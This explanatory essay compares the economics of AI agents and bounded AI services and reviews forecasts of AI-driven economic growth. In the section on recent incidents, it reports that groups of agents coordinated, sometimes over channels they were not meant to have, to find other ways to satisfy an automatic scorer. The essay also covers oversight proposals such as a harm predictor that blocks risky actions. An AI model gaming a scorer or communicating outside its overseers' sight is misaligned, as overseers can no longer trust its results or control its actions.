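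It also needs an equation for how f grows, which the automation framework in *GATE* could supply. A combined model could reproduce Tool World's production equation by setting f to zero, and Agent World's by setting f to one and v to zero. The values of f, v and χ would then represent agency, so running the model once with values for agents and once with values for services would show how much growth an economy loses by using services instead of agents.

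## Why firms may choose agents instead

Sytsma compared an economy of tools with an economy of agents, but in practice each firm would choose which to use. Even if narrow services were enough for rapid growth, a firm that could earn more with an agent would have little reason to use only services. An economy of services would therefore last only if agents added little profit, or if law, liability or caution kept firms from using them.

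### Faster action and better learning

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs, which only supply information and leave people to approve and carry out every action.

The economic argument for agents is that they can finish jobs faster because they don't wait for human approval. Approval limits the speed of a job, just as human checking limits output per worker, and it slows jobs by a larger factor as AI gets faster. If the AI and the approver each need ten minutes, removing the approver halves the time the job takes. If the AI needs only one minute and the approver still needs ten, removing the approver cuts the time from 11 minutes to one. At some point, removing the approver is worthwhile even if the AI's judgement is somewhat worse than the person's.

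Gwern's other argument is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer knows that a bracket breaks at some load below 1,000 kilograms and wants to find that load, but each test needs a new bracket. A system that picks each load based on the last result can start at 500 kilograms, halve the remaining range each time, and find the limit to within a kilogram after ten tests. With loads picked at random, the same precision would take on the order of a thousand tests. Gwern applies this reasoning to choosing training examples, deciding how long to work on a hard question, and designing neural networks. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions those games didn't contain.

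Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build, that training them can take much more computing power, and that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

Both arguments work well against a system that only answers questions, but they are much weaker against services that act within limits. A system that chooses ten loads, reports the result and stops is a bounded agent with a fixed question and budget. Some of Gwern's examples involve even less freedom, such as a network that decides which part of a picture to process in more detail. So the essay gives firms good reasons to let a system choose its own steps within a task, but few reasons to give it an open-ended task.

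The best reason it gives for open-ended tasks is that customers want outcomes instead of advice. People would rather be at their destination than know the route, and would rather have a machine that makes money than a good stock tip. Of these two tasks, only making money is open-ended, since a trip ends when the passenger arrives.

### What services could supply instead

Drexler starts from what customers pay for, such as a self-driving car, a spacecraft design or patient care. He argues that if services can supply all of these, and other services can develop whatever is missing, a general agent would offer customers nothing more. Buyers of separate services can also compare rival proposals and have an independent system look for faults.

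Services could match an agent's abilities and still cost more. If handing work between services and checking it is expensive, a firm that uses an agent to avoid those steps can sell the same product for less.

Drexler accepts that AI will make fast tactical decisions but expects people to keep the strategic ones. His example is US nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades even though it provides for an immediate response to an attack. People can take their time approving a plan that machines then carry out quickly. In an emergency, someone could still scan a list of good options and pick one by instinct. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, because delegating increasingly high-level decisions adds risk and brings less and less benefit.

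But competition can force people out. Drexler mentions that senior people might lose the trust of more powerful people. A chief executive who keeps overruling good AI advice could lose the board's trust this way. Drexler also thinks somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, since many people want to and advanced services would make it easier. His claim that the economy doesn't need such agents is compatible with firms using them anyway.

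### A trading desk and a drug trial

How much speed a firm gains by dropping approval depends on how long the rest of the job takes. The times in this table are invented.

| Job | Time without approval | Approval | Speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a stock trade | 1 millisecond | 1 second | About 1,000 times |
| Processing an invoice | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 7 times |
| Designing a bracket | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1.2 times |
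| Testing a drug | 8 years | 1 month | 1.01 times |

Gwern is clearly right that nobody can approve each trade in fast trading, and Drexler agrees. But a trading program can still be a bounded agent, with limits on what it may buy and how much it may lose, and people can review its strategy after the market closes. The limits have to work automatically, because people may be too slow to help. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where software malfunctioned and people struggled to find the problem before the losses mounted. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh note that trading algorithms probably worsened the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

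Much of the profit from faster trading also comes at the expense of slower traders. If every firm doubles its speed, none gains much, and the economy produces hardly anything more. So competition can push firms towards agents even where agents add little to growth. For the same reason, a rule that slowed all traders equally might reduce output very little.

Speed matters much less in drug research, where a committee that spends a month choosing the compound adds only about 1 percent to the total time. The quality of the committee's choice matters most. Drexler uses biomedical research as an example of work in which human oversight is part of the task and is usually required by law and professional rules. AI could help by describing what each research proposal would mean for patients.

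Chess suggests that people may not remain good at choosing among options from an AI. According to Gwern, grandmasters playing with computer help at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing, and people added a lot by picking from its suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Hadfield and Koh cite a similar result from a fact-checking experiment, in which AI alone did better than people and AI together.

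A model by Zhong (2025) helps to explain this. Each decision-maker in a sequence may correct errors or introduce new ones, and the one with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should come last. Suppose 20 percent of the initial choices are wrong. The AI corrects 90 percent of errors and spoils 1 percent of correct choices, while a person corrects 60 percent and spoils 2 percent.

| Who reviews the choices | Errors that remain |
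|---|---|
| AI alone | 2.8% |
| AI first, then the person | 3.1% |
| The person first, then AI | 1.9% |

With these numbers, the person's input still helps, but the person shouldn't make the final decision. A firm that requires final human approval does worse than one with no human reviewer.

This reasoning applies only where people agree on what counts as an error. Chess players agree on what winning means, but patients disagree about how much discomfort a longer life is worth. Someone has to decide how to weigh the two before an AI can tell a good choice from a bad one. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that set goals. If a company only wants the compound most likely to pass its trial, he has less reason to expect people to keep the final decision.

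### Why the pressure may grow

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, conclude much as Gwern does that the AI systems with the largest effects will probably be fully autonomous agents. They accept that a highly capable system need not be an agent, but they expect economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight, because human feedback is slow and expensive. Their conclusion is a judgement made in a short discussion, and they don't estimate how strong the pressure is.

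Their figures on computing costs suggest it will increase, though. They estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. Suppose a task needs $10 of computing and $10 of human review. After three years at that pace, the computing would cost 16 cents and review would make up 98 percent of the total, so dropping the review would save nearly all the remaining cost. A firm whose tasks were all similar could review a sample instead.

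Hadfield and Koh consider what happens once many firms use agents. An agent may work better with other agents of the same type, so its value to one firm can depend on what that firm's suppliers and customers use. A factory might gain little from a purchasing agent while its suppliers still answer by email, but gain a lot once they have sales agents that reply in seconds. Adoption could therefore be slow at first and then rise suddenly.

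Agents could also change which firms survive. Economists think firms are limited in size partly because it is hard to pass on knowledge and motivate staff. Agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. Agents also produce data as they work, which a large firm can use to improve every copy it runs. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs abruptly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries. Such firms might have less use for a market in narrow services because they could coordinate most of the work internally.

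But what is profitable for a firm isn't always good for the economy. Hadfield and Koh review evidence that independent pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners. Each firm might also want a bargaining agent that holds out for a better deal, and if all the agents hold out, good deals fall through. Most of their chapter consists of open questions, including how much efficiency an economy would lose if people had to make all the final decisions.

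### The market in 2026

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 and the coding agent Codex in May. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful, more common and more important to the economy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, says AI companies make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. It adds that developers can't prevent this just by wanting docile tools, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

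The share of the AI industry's revenue that comes from agents is hard to measure, because the same monthly subscription or per-token price can cover a single translation or a day of work by a coding agent. Even a precise split would not show whether agents are displacing services, because a coding agent that fixes one bug and stops counts as both. A more useful figure would be the share of spending on systems whose tasks have no set end or renew automatically.

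Recent incidents have made the risks of agents clearer. Genewein and colleagues cite 2026 reports by METR and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on groups of agents that behaved in ways nobody intended. They describe a common pattern in which ordinary methods fail and agents with large amounts of computing power coordinate, sometimes over channels they were not meant to have, to look for other ways to satisfy an automatic scorer. The Singapore Consensus calls for isolated test environments, ways to identify agents, and better safety evaluations, all of which add to the cost of using agents.

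Suppose an agent saves a firm $50,000 a year compared with a bounded service. If one in 100 such firms has a $2 million incident each year, the expected loss is $20,000 per firm, and the agent is still worthwhile. If one in 40 does, the expected loss cancels the saving. If the supplier pauses the agent for two weeks, the firm loses only about $1,900 of the saving, unless it no longer has anyone who can do the work by hand. For ordinary users, then, the risk of a serious incident probably matters more than the risk of a short pause.

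### Proposals to keep AI non-agentic

Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes, made an early case for tool AI. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and displays the result, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and lets the driver choose. Karnofsky expected a very capable tool to be "extraordinarily useful", citing as evidence that nearly all existing software could run this way. That was a reasonable point about the software of the early 2010s, but it doesn't show how much output an economy would lose if people had to carry out every recommendation. The closest thing to an estimate is RAND's Tool World, where median annual growth is 2.6 percentage points lower than with agents.

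In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a more ambitious system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions of agents, and support safer AI research. They expect it to speed up science dramatically, including in healthcare. Their main argument for this is that a system can form hypotheses and design experiments without having goals of its own.

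If that is right, Scientist AI could keep some of the learning advantage that Gwern attributes to agents. It could name 500 kilograms as the most informative load to test next and leave the test to an engineer. A later version of the design makes this less certain. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the predictor on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the effects of its own answers. This should keep it from learning to influence the world, but it is unclear how freely developers could then train it on results from experiments it suggested.

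The 2026 design also allows for agents. Separate software takes a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the predictor estimates how likely each action is to cause harm. The system blocks an action if it raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by more than a set amount compared with not acting. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. If the probability of harm is, say, 1 in 10,000 without the patch and 1 in 1,000 with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a system with a limit of 1 would block the patch.

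Such a check could weaken Gwern's argument about speed, since the predictor might approve most actions much faster than a person could. Firms would then use agents, but the predictor would keep them from taking the riskiest actions. How much output would be lost depends on how often the predictor blocked harmless actions. If a job needs 100 actions and people have to review the 5 percent that the predictor blocks, they would still have five decisions to make, and those could still be the slowest part of the job.

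The evidence for this is theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given their assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are. They list requirements for the step that turns ordinary text into suitable training data, but not a method for meeting them. Nobody can yet measure what the complete system would cost or how much it would add to growth.

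### Holding back alone

The usual reply to these proposals is that a country or firm that gives up agents will fall behind those that don't. At the median growth rates in RAND's comparison, a country using only tools would have an economy about 22 percent smaller after ten years than a country using agents. Genewein and colleagues add that developers may move to places with weaker rules, and that over time competition favours states that adopt technologies making them richer or more powerful.

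A company that sells only question-answering systems may not keep its own customers from using agents. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that someone can turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. A short program can run this loop. To prevent this, the company would need to control how customers use its systems as well as how it trains them.

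Bengio and colleagues agree that competition selects for more agentic systems, and see global coordination as the only way to avoid this. They hope that safe systems would make an agreement easier, because countries could accept limits on the most dangerous agents without giving up most of the benefits of AI. This is plausible, but it depends on safe systems being nearly as useful as agents. If agents were much more useful, each country would still have a strong incentive to cheat.

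Limiting open-ended goals would leave a smaller gap than banning all agency. The country could still have self-driving taxis, repair robots and coding agents that stop when the job is done. The 22 percent figure is based on keeping a person in every task, so it probably overstates what this country would lose. Regulators would have to decide when a series of bounded tasks adds up to an open-ended one. They could, for instance, require a person to renew an agent's budget after a fixed period.

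Liability could have a similar effect without a ban. If owners had to pay for the harm their agents caused, firms would have reason to choose a bounded service wherever an agent's extra profit was smaller than its extra risk. Hadfield and Koh discuss making a registered person or company liable for everything an agent does, though courts are often reluctant to hold people responsible for harm they couldn't foresee. They also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance.

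Genewein and colleagues cite research finding strong public support for regulating advanced AI, even when respondents are told that regulation could delay AI's benefits. They think large accidents could strengthen this support, but economic and military rivalry might override it.

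## Growth forecasts and measured effects so far

Forecasts of annual economic growth with AI range from about 2 percent to 45 percent, and most of the high ones do not depend on agents. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 chapter by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, collects existing forecasts and leaves out AI that could do everything a person can. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer future growth from what technology companies are spending now.

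The table sets them beside the other forecasts in this literature. "Extra" means percentage points on top of ordinary growth.

| Study | What AI does | Horizon | Growth per year | What the result needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Makes some of today's tasks cheaper | 10 years | 0.07 points extra | Neither agents nor full automation |
| Forecasts in the White House chapter | Replaces people in part of their work | Mostly 8 to 10 years | About 0.1 to 3.8 points extra | Neither |
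| Hanson, in the same chapter | Does every human task | Long run | 45% | Full automation |
| Karger and colleagues, main forecast | Whatever respondents expect | To 2050 | 2.5% | Neither |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI progress | Beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 2050 | 3.5% | Scenario includes agents and robots |
| RAND, Tool World | Speeds up human researchers | To 2045 | 2.0% (median) | Neither |
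| RAND, Agent World | Works in place of people | To 2045 | 4.6% (median) | Agents |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | Takes part in 4% of tasks | 2030 | 2.4% | Neither |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | Takes part in 12% of tasks | 2030 | 5.4% | Neither |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | Takes part in 30% of tasks | 2030 | 15.4% | Wide automation, not full |
| Wachter and Wachter, to 2030 | Becomes 2.7 to 20 times as productive as a sector | 2024–2030 | 0.8 to 8.3 points extra | Neither |
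| Wachter and Wachter, long run | Comes to produce nearly all output | After 2030 | About 7% | Neither |
| GATE, default | Can do 30% of tasks | When AI reaches that share | May exceed 20% | Wide automation, not full |

The Council counts agentic AI as narrow, so the forecasts in the White House chapter do not exclude agents. The Council discusses agency only in relation to jobs. It expects AI to create new kinds of work, as earlier technologies did, unless AI becomes able to work as independently as people or raises productivity without creating new demand for labour.

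The Council also has a political interest in high growth figures because it works for the president, and much of the chapter promotes his policies. The Council credits his deregulation with adding 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades. Goldman Sachs expects a similar annual boost from AI, but for one decade.

### Building a forecast from tasks

Korinek and colleagues published their three scenarios through the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI company Anthropic, and took some of their starting values from records of how people use Claude. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14 percent of the work people do, and that people used it for about 10 percent of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The scenarios diverge from this starting point.

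| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The step from tasks to productivity is close to Hulten's theorem:

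TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × work within reach × share done with AI × gain

The 57 percent gain in the substantial scenario is 0.45 in natural logarithms, so the scenario gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent. The full model gives 3.1 percent. Acemoglu multiplied the same kinds of quantities and got a much smaller number, so the disagreement is over the inputs.

GDP rises by more than TFP because AI raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. If capital responded much more slowly, the GDP gain would fall from 32 to 21 percent. If investors supplied any amount of capital at today's return, the gain would rise to 43 percent.

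The 15.4 percent rate applies only to the final year. From mid-2026 to the start of 2030, GDP in the extreme scenario rises by 40 percent, or about 10 percent a year on average. Korinek and colleagues do not extend the scenarios past 2030, largely because they leave out robotics. In their model, AI can eventually spread to all cognitive work, which employs 62 percent of workers, but not to other work. Faster research adds well under 1 percent to productivity in every scenario, because physical tasks limit research and the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

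Automation has little effect on output in Korinek and colleagues' model. Their extreme scenario has an automation share of 90 percent, which they describe as a world in which agentic use is normal. About half of the use of Claude's chat service already looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use through its API. In one test with slow-moving capital, they kept the substantial scenario's reach, use and gains but switched to the extreme scenario's automation share, slower re-employment and lack of new human tasks. The switch raised GDP in 2030 from 6.4 to 7.2 percent above the path without AI, while total labour income fell. Fast growth in this model comes from wide use and large gains per task. Services without agency would produce the same growth if they achieved both, though the paper provides no evidence that they could.

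### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter base their analysis on investment instead of task estimates. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027. They reason that profit-seeking firms would not spend this much unless they expected AI equipment to become far more productive.

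To work out how much more productive, they treat the 2022 spending as just enough to replace worn-out equipment. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the companies had $620 billion of it. In the model, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. Investment from 2024 to 2027, about $2,452 billion in total, has to pay for the larger stock and for three further years of wear:

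rise in productivity = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7 times

The 0.75 is the part of the old stock that survives the first year, and the 1.75 is one unit of new stock plus replacing a quarter of it each year for three years.

The AI sector produced about 3.1 percent of output before this jump, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5 percent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. With one further jump, the total gain is 20 percent of GDP, and with two it is 58 percent. (Their introduction gives about 40 percent for two jumps, but the abstract and the results table both give 58.) The investment data support only the first 5 percent, and the larger gains depend on assumed future breakthroughs.

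They also add the AI sector's output to everyone else's, so the rest of the economy never becomes a bottleneck. In their highest scenario, AI output becomes about 20 times as large. If the other 97 percent of the economy stayed the same size and had an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with AI output, GDP would then rise by about 3 percent instead of 58. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that such a bottleneck could limit growth, and treat their uncertainty about further jumps as covering it.

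The long-run figure of 7 percent comes from share prices. In May 2026, a year's dividends on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were about 1 percent of share prices. If investors require a return of 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter reproduce this rate by assuming a 4 percent chance each year of another jump in AI productivity. But companies also buy back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits. If buybacks accounted for 1.5 percentage points of the expected growth, the same method would give 5.5 percent.

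Even without that correction, the whole economy grows at 7 percent only once AI produces nearly all output. In the scenario with no further jump by 2030, the expected gain by 2050 is 30 percent of GDP, or about one extra percentage point of growth a year.

Investment reflects what managers believe, and they can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which far exceeded what customers turned out to need. Rivals may also overbuild if each expects to win most of the market. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School. Jonathan Wachter works for Point72, an investment firm, and the paper does not represent the firm's views.

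### What people expect

Karger and colleagues got much lower forecasts when they surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records, and the general public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 percent growth a year. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* notes that eight of the nine major institutions in the study's comparison forecast slower growth.

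On average, the economists surveyed gave a 61 percent chance of at least moderate AI progress by 2030 and a 14 percent chance of rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI matches people on cost and reliability, but respondents had to judge for themselves how much firms would use AI.

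Even if AI progresses so rapidly that machines outperform people at most work, economists expect growth of 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050. AI experts expect 3.7 and 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar.

Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists the economists' other answers for this scenario, which are reasonably consistent with each other. They expect TFP to grow by 2.5 percent a year in 2050, up from 1 percent now. If capital grows as fast as output and labour's exponent is 0.7, output per worker grows by about 3.6 percent a year. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent, which lowers annual output growth by about half a percentage point, while population growth adds a little back.

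The AI in this scenario is more capable than in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where it affects only cognitive work, yet the economists forecast a growth rate for 2030 that is less than a quarter as high. They defended their main forecasts by citing past growth, slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure, and these reasons probably influenced their answers here too. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. The survey does not show how much of this disagreement is about adoption and how much about bottlenecks.

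Growth forecasts based on surveys depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults which tasks AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then put the answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, with the middle half of results between 3 and 10 percent. When the other survey asked the public to forecast growth directly, the answer was 2.5 percent. People may be optimistic about AI at work without thinking through the effect on GDP, or they may sensibly allow for obstacles that the model leaves out.

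Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey by Karger and colleagues. The lead authors work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute.

### AI in the GDP figures

US GDP in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of this growth, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. For the first half of 2025, the White House chapter attributes growth at an annual rate of 1.3 percent to AI investment.

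Neither figure measures how much AI has raised productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody finds a good use for it. The lowest forecasts of AI's effect are about what it adds to productivity over a decade, so the Council is mistaken in arguing that its figure seems to rule them out. Even if the two could be compared directly, growth at an annual rate of 1.3 percent raises GDP by only about 0.65 percent in half a year, less than the lowest forecast in the chapter's table.

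Investment also adds to growth only while it keeps rising. The five companies' planned increase for 2026, about $374 billion, equals 1.2 percent of US GDP, though some of it pays for imported equipment or for data centres abroad. If they then spent the same amount every year, the direct contribution to growth would fall to zero. Their total spending in 2026 would be about 2.4 percent of GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom and 2.6 percent for US railway investment in 1854.

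Productivity gains usually come some time after firms adopt a new technology. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Council attributes much of the productivity growth of the 1990s to technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

The gain from AI so far may be too small to see. With Korinek and colleagues' mid-2026 values, the formula for TFP gives a total gain of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent, which ordinary changes in the business cycle could easily hide. Almost all of the difference between their three scenarios appears after 2027, so today's GDP figures are compatible with any of them.

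### A fast-growing sector with falling prices

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, that AI output in the United States grows by more than 2,000 percent a year. They convert data centres' electricity use into hours of work by AI chips, then multiply by the cost of renting those chips. This gives spending of $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.

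They then adjust for quality. The price of a token from a model of given ability fell about 97 percent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer of given quality fell 94 percent, to about one-sixteenth. With 2.4 times as much spending and 16 times as much output per dollar, the output of AI models rose about 39-fold. Training of new models, which they assume is the other half of the sector, grew about ninefold.

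Very little of the growth in AI output appears in GDP. Suppose a design firm spends $1,000 on AI in each of two years and gets 16 times as many draft designs in the second. If it still sells the same number of finished designs at the same price, GDP does not change, because the drafts are an intermediate good. Statistical agencies also spread AI activity across many industries and rarely adjust prices by more than 20 or 30 percent a year.

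Korinek and McKelvey view the sector as a whole by imagining every data centre and AI laboratory on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland. The island's GDP would have been about $250 billion in 2025. This is about 0.8 percent of US GDP and similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that mismeasurement of AI is probably still too small to change the headline growth figures much. As an upper bound, they calculate that US growth in 2025 would have been 4 percentage points higher, or about 6 percent in total, if all the quality gains in AI had passed into final products. They accept that a higher benchmark score may be worth little to a customer, and they do not claim that the US had such rapid growth unnoticed, which would be hard to believe.

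They expect this to change if AI replaces labour widely. The price of AI work might then depend on the wages it saves instead of the price of last year's model, and could fall more slowly. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute and helped write its scenarios, as well as the review of growth theory with Trammell, so these studies are not independent of one another.

### Adoption and gains at work

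Surveys of AI use give very different numbers because they measure different things.

| Measure | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods and services, September 2025 (Census Bureau) | About 10% | White House |
| US firms using AI, late 2025 (Census Bureau) | 18% | Korinek and colleagues |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | Korinek and colleagues |
| US workers using generative AI at work | About 40% | White House |
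| Businesses paying for an AI subscription | 45% | White House |
| Work within AI's reach that people do with AI, mid-2026 | About 10% | Korinek and colleagues |

The first figure was below 4 percent in 2023, so adoption has grown quickly. The further rise to 18 percent within a few months probably comes more from a broader measure than from new users. Growth depends most on the estimate in the last row. Korinek and colleagues set it well below the share of firms using AI because those firms use AI for few of their tasks, and only some of the time.

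The gains per task are also smaller in practice than estimates based on chat conversations. Researchers at Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude that AI made people about five times as productive at the tasks they brought to it. Korinek and colleagues instead start from gains of 35 to 57 percent, based on field trials and leading firms. People may bring Claude the tasks it does best, and the conversations don't include the time people later spend checking and correcting the results.

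The 14 percent gain in customer service that Acemoglu used comes from one of the best-known field studies of a narrow AI system. The system suggests replies while an operator talks to a customer, and Baily and colleagues report that operators resolved more problems with it. Operators still take every call. If call centres make up 5 percent of a company's costs, a gain of this size cuts total costs by about 0.6 percent, and the system can't improve the other 95 percent.

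In experiments with writers, people who used ChatGPT spent a smaller share of their time drafting and a larger share thinking of ideas and editing. This matches the prediction of the models with bottleneck tasks that the steps a tool does not do will take up more of the job. Baily and colleagues also cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80 percent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide profits.

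Large-scale replacement of people by AI services should show up in employment data, but Karger and colleagues review several studies with mixed results. One found that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to others. A Danish study found a similar decline but little connection with whether the employer used generative AI, so something else may have caused it. A third found that wages in highly exposed US industries had not fallen. This looks more like the start of an adjustment than widespread replacement, although fewer people starting in exposed jobs would also be one of the first signs of widespread replacement.

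### Why earlier technologies left growth near 2 percent

Electricity, cars and computers transformed the US economy while long-run growth in income per person stayed close to 2 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter list how much income per person rose in several historical episodes, and average growth rates can be calculated from these figures.

| Episode | Period | Income per person rose | Average growth per year |
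|---|---|---|---|
| First British Industrial Revolution | 1760–1840 | 1.7 times | 0.7% |
| US railway era | 1850–1910 | 2.8 times | 1.7% |
| US second industrial revolution | 1870–1920 | 2.4 times | 1.8% |
| Japan after the war | 1945–1970 | 10 times | 9.6% |
| South Korea | 1960–1990 | 13 times | 8.9% |

Japan and South Korea, like China later, were catching up with richer countries, and Japan was also recovering from World War II. A country at the technological frontier has to wait for new methods and then takes decades to spread them.

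A single invention raises growth only until firms have adopted it, so steady growth can come from many overlapping boosts. Baily and colleagues call a technology general-purpose if it sets off a series of these boosts, as electricity did. Without electricity and computers, growth would probably have fallen below 2 percent as the gains from older technologies faded.

AI could be the next major wave of technology without raising the growth rate. The White House chapter cites an estimate that information technology raised US GDP by about 14 percent, or about half a point a year over 25 years. To raise growth from 2 to 6 percent, AI would have to deliver a gain of that size roughly every three years, on top of the existing 2 percent growth. US growth was 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom.

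This history is good evidence against expecting rapid growth from a few successful services, or from any technology that firms take decades to adopt, but it is weaker evidence about services that cover most kinds of work. Korinek and McKelvey point out that computers and the internet made people more productive but still needed human time and attention, which limited how much they could add. Call-centre assistants need human time and attention too. A self-driving taxi does not need a driver's time, but no economy in the historical record had machines that replaced people that completely across most occupations.
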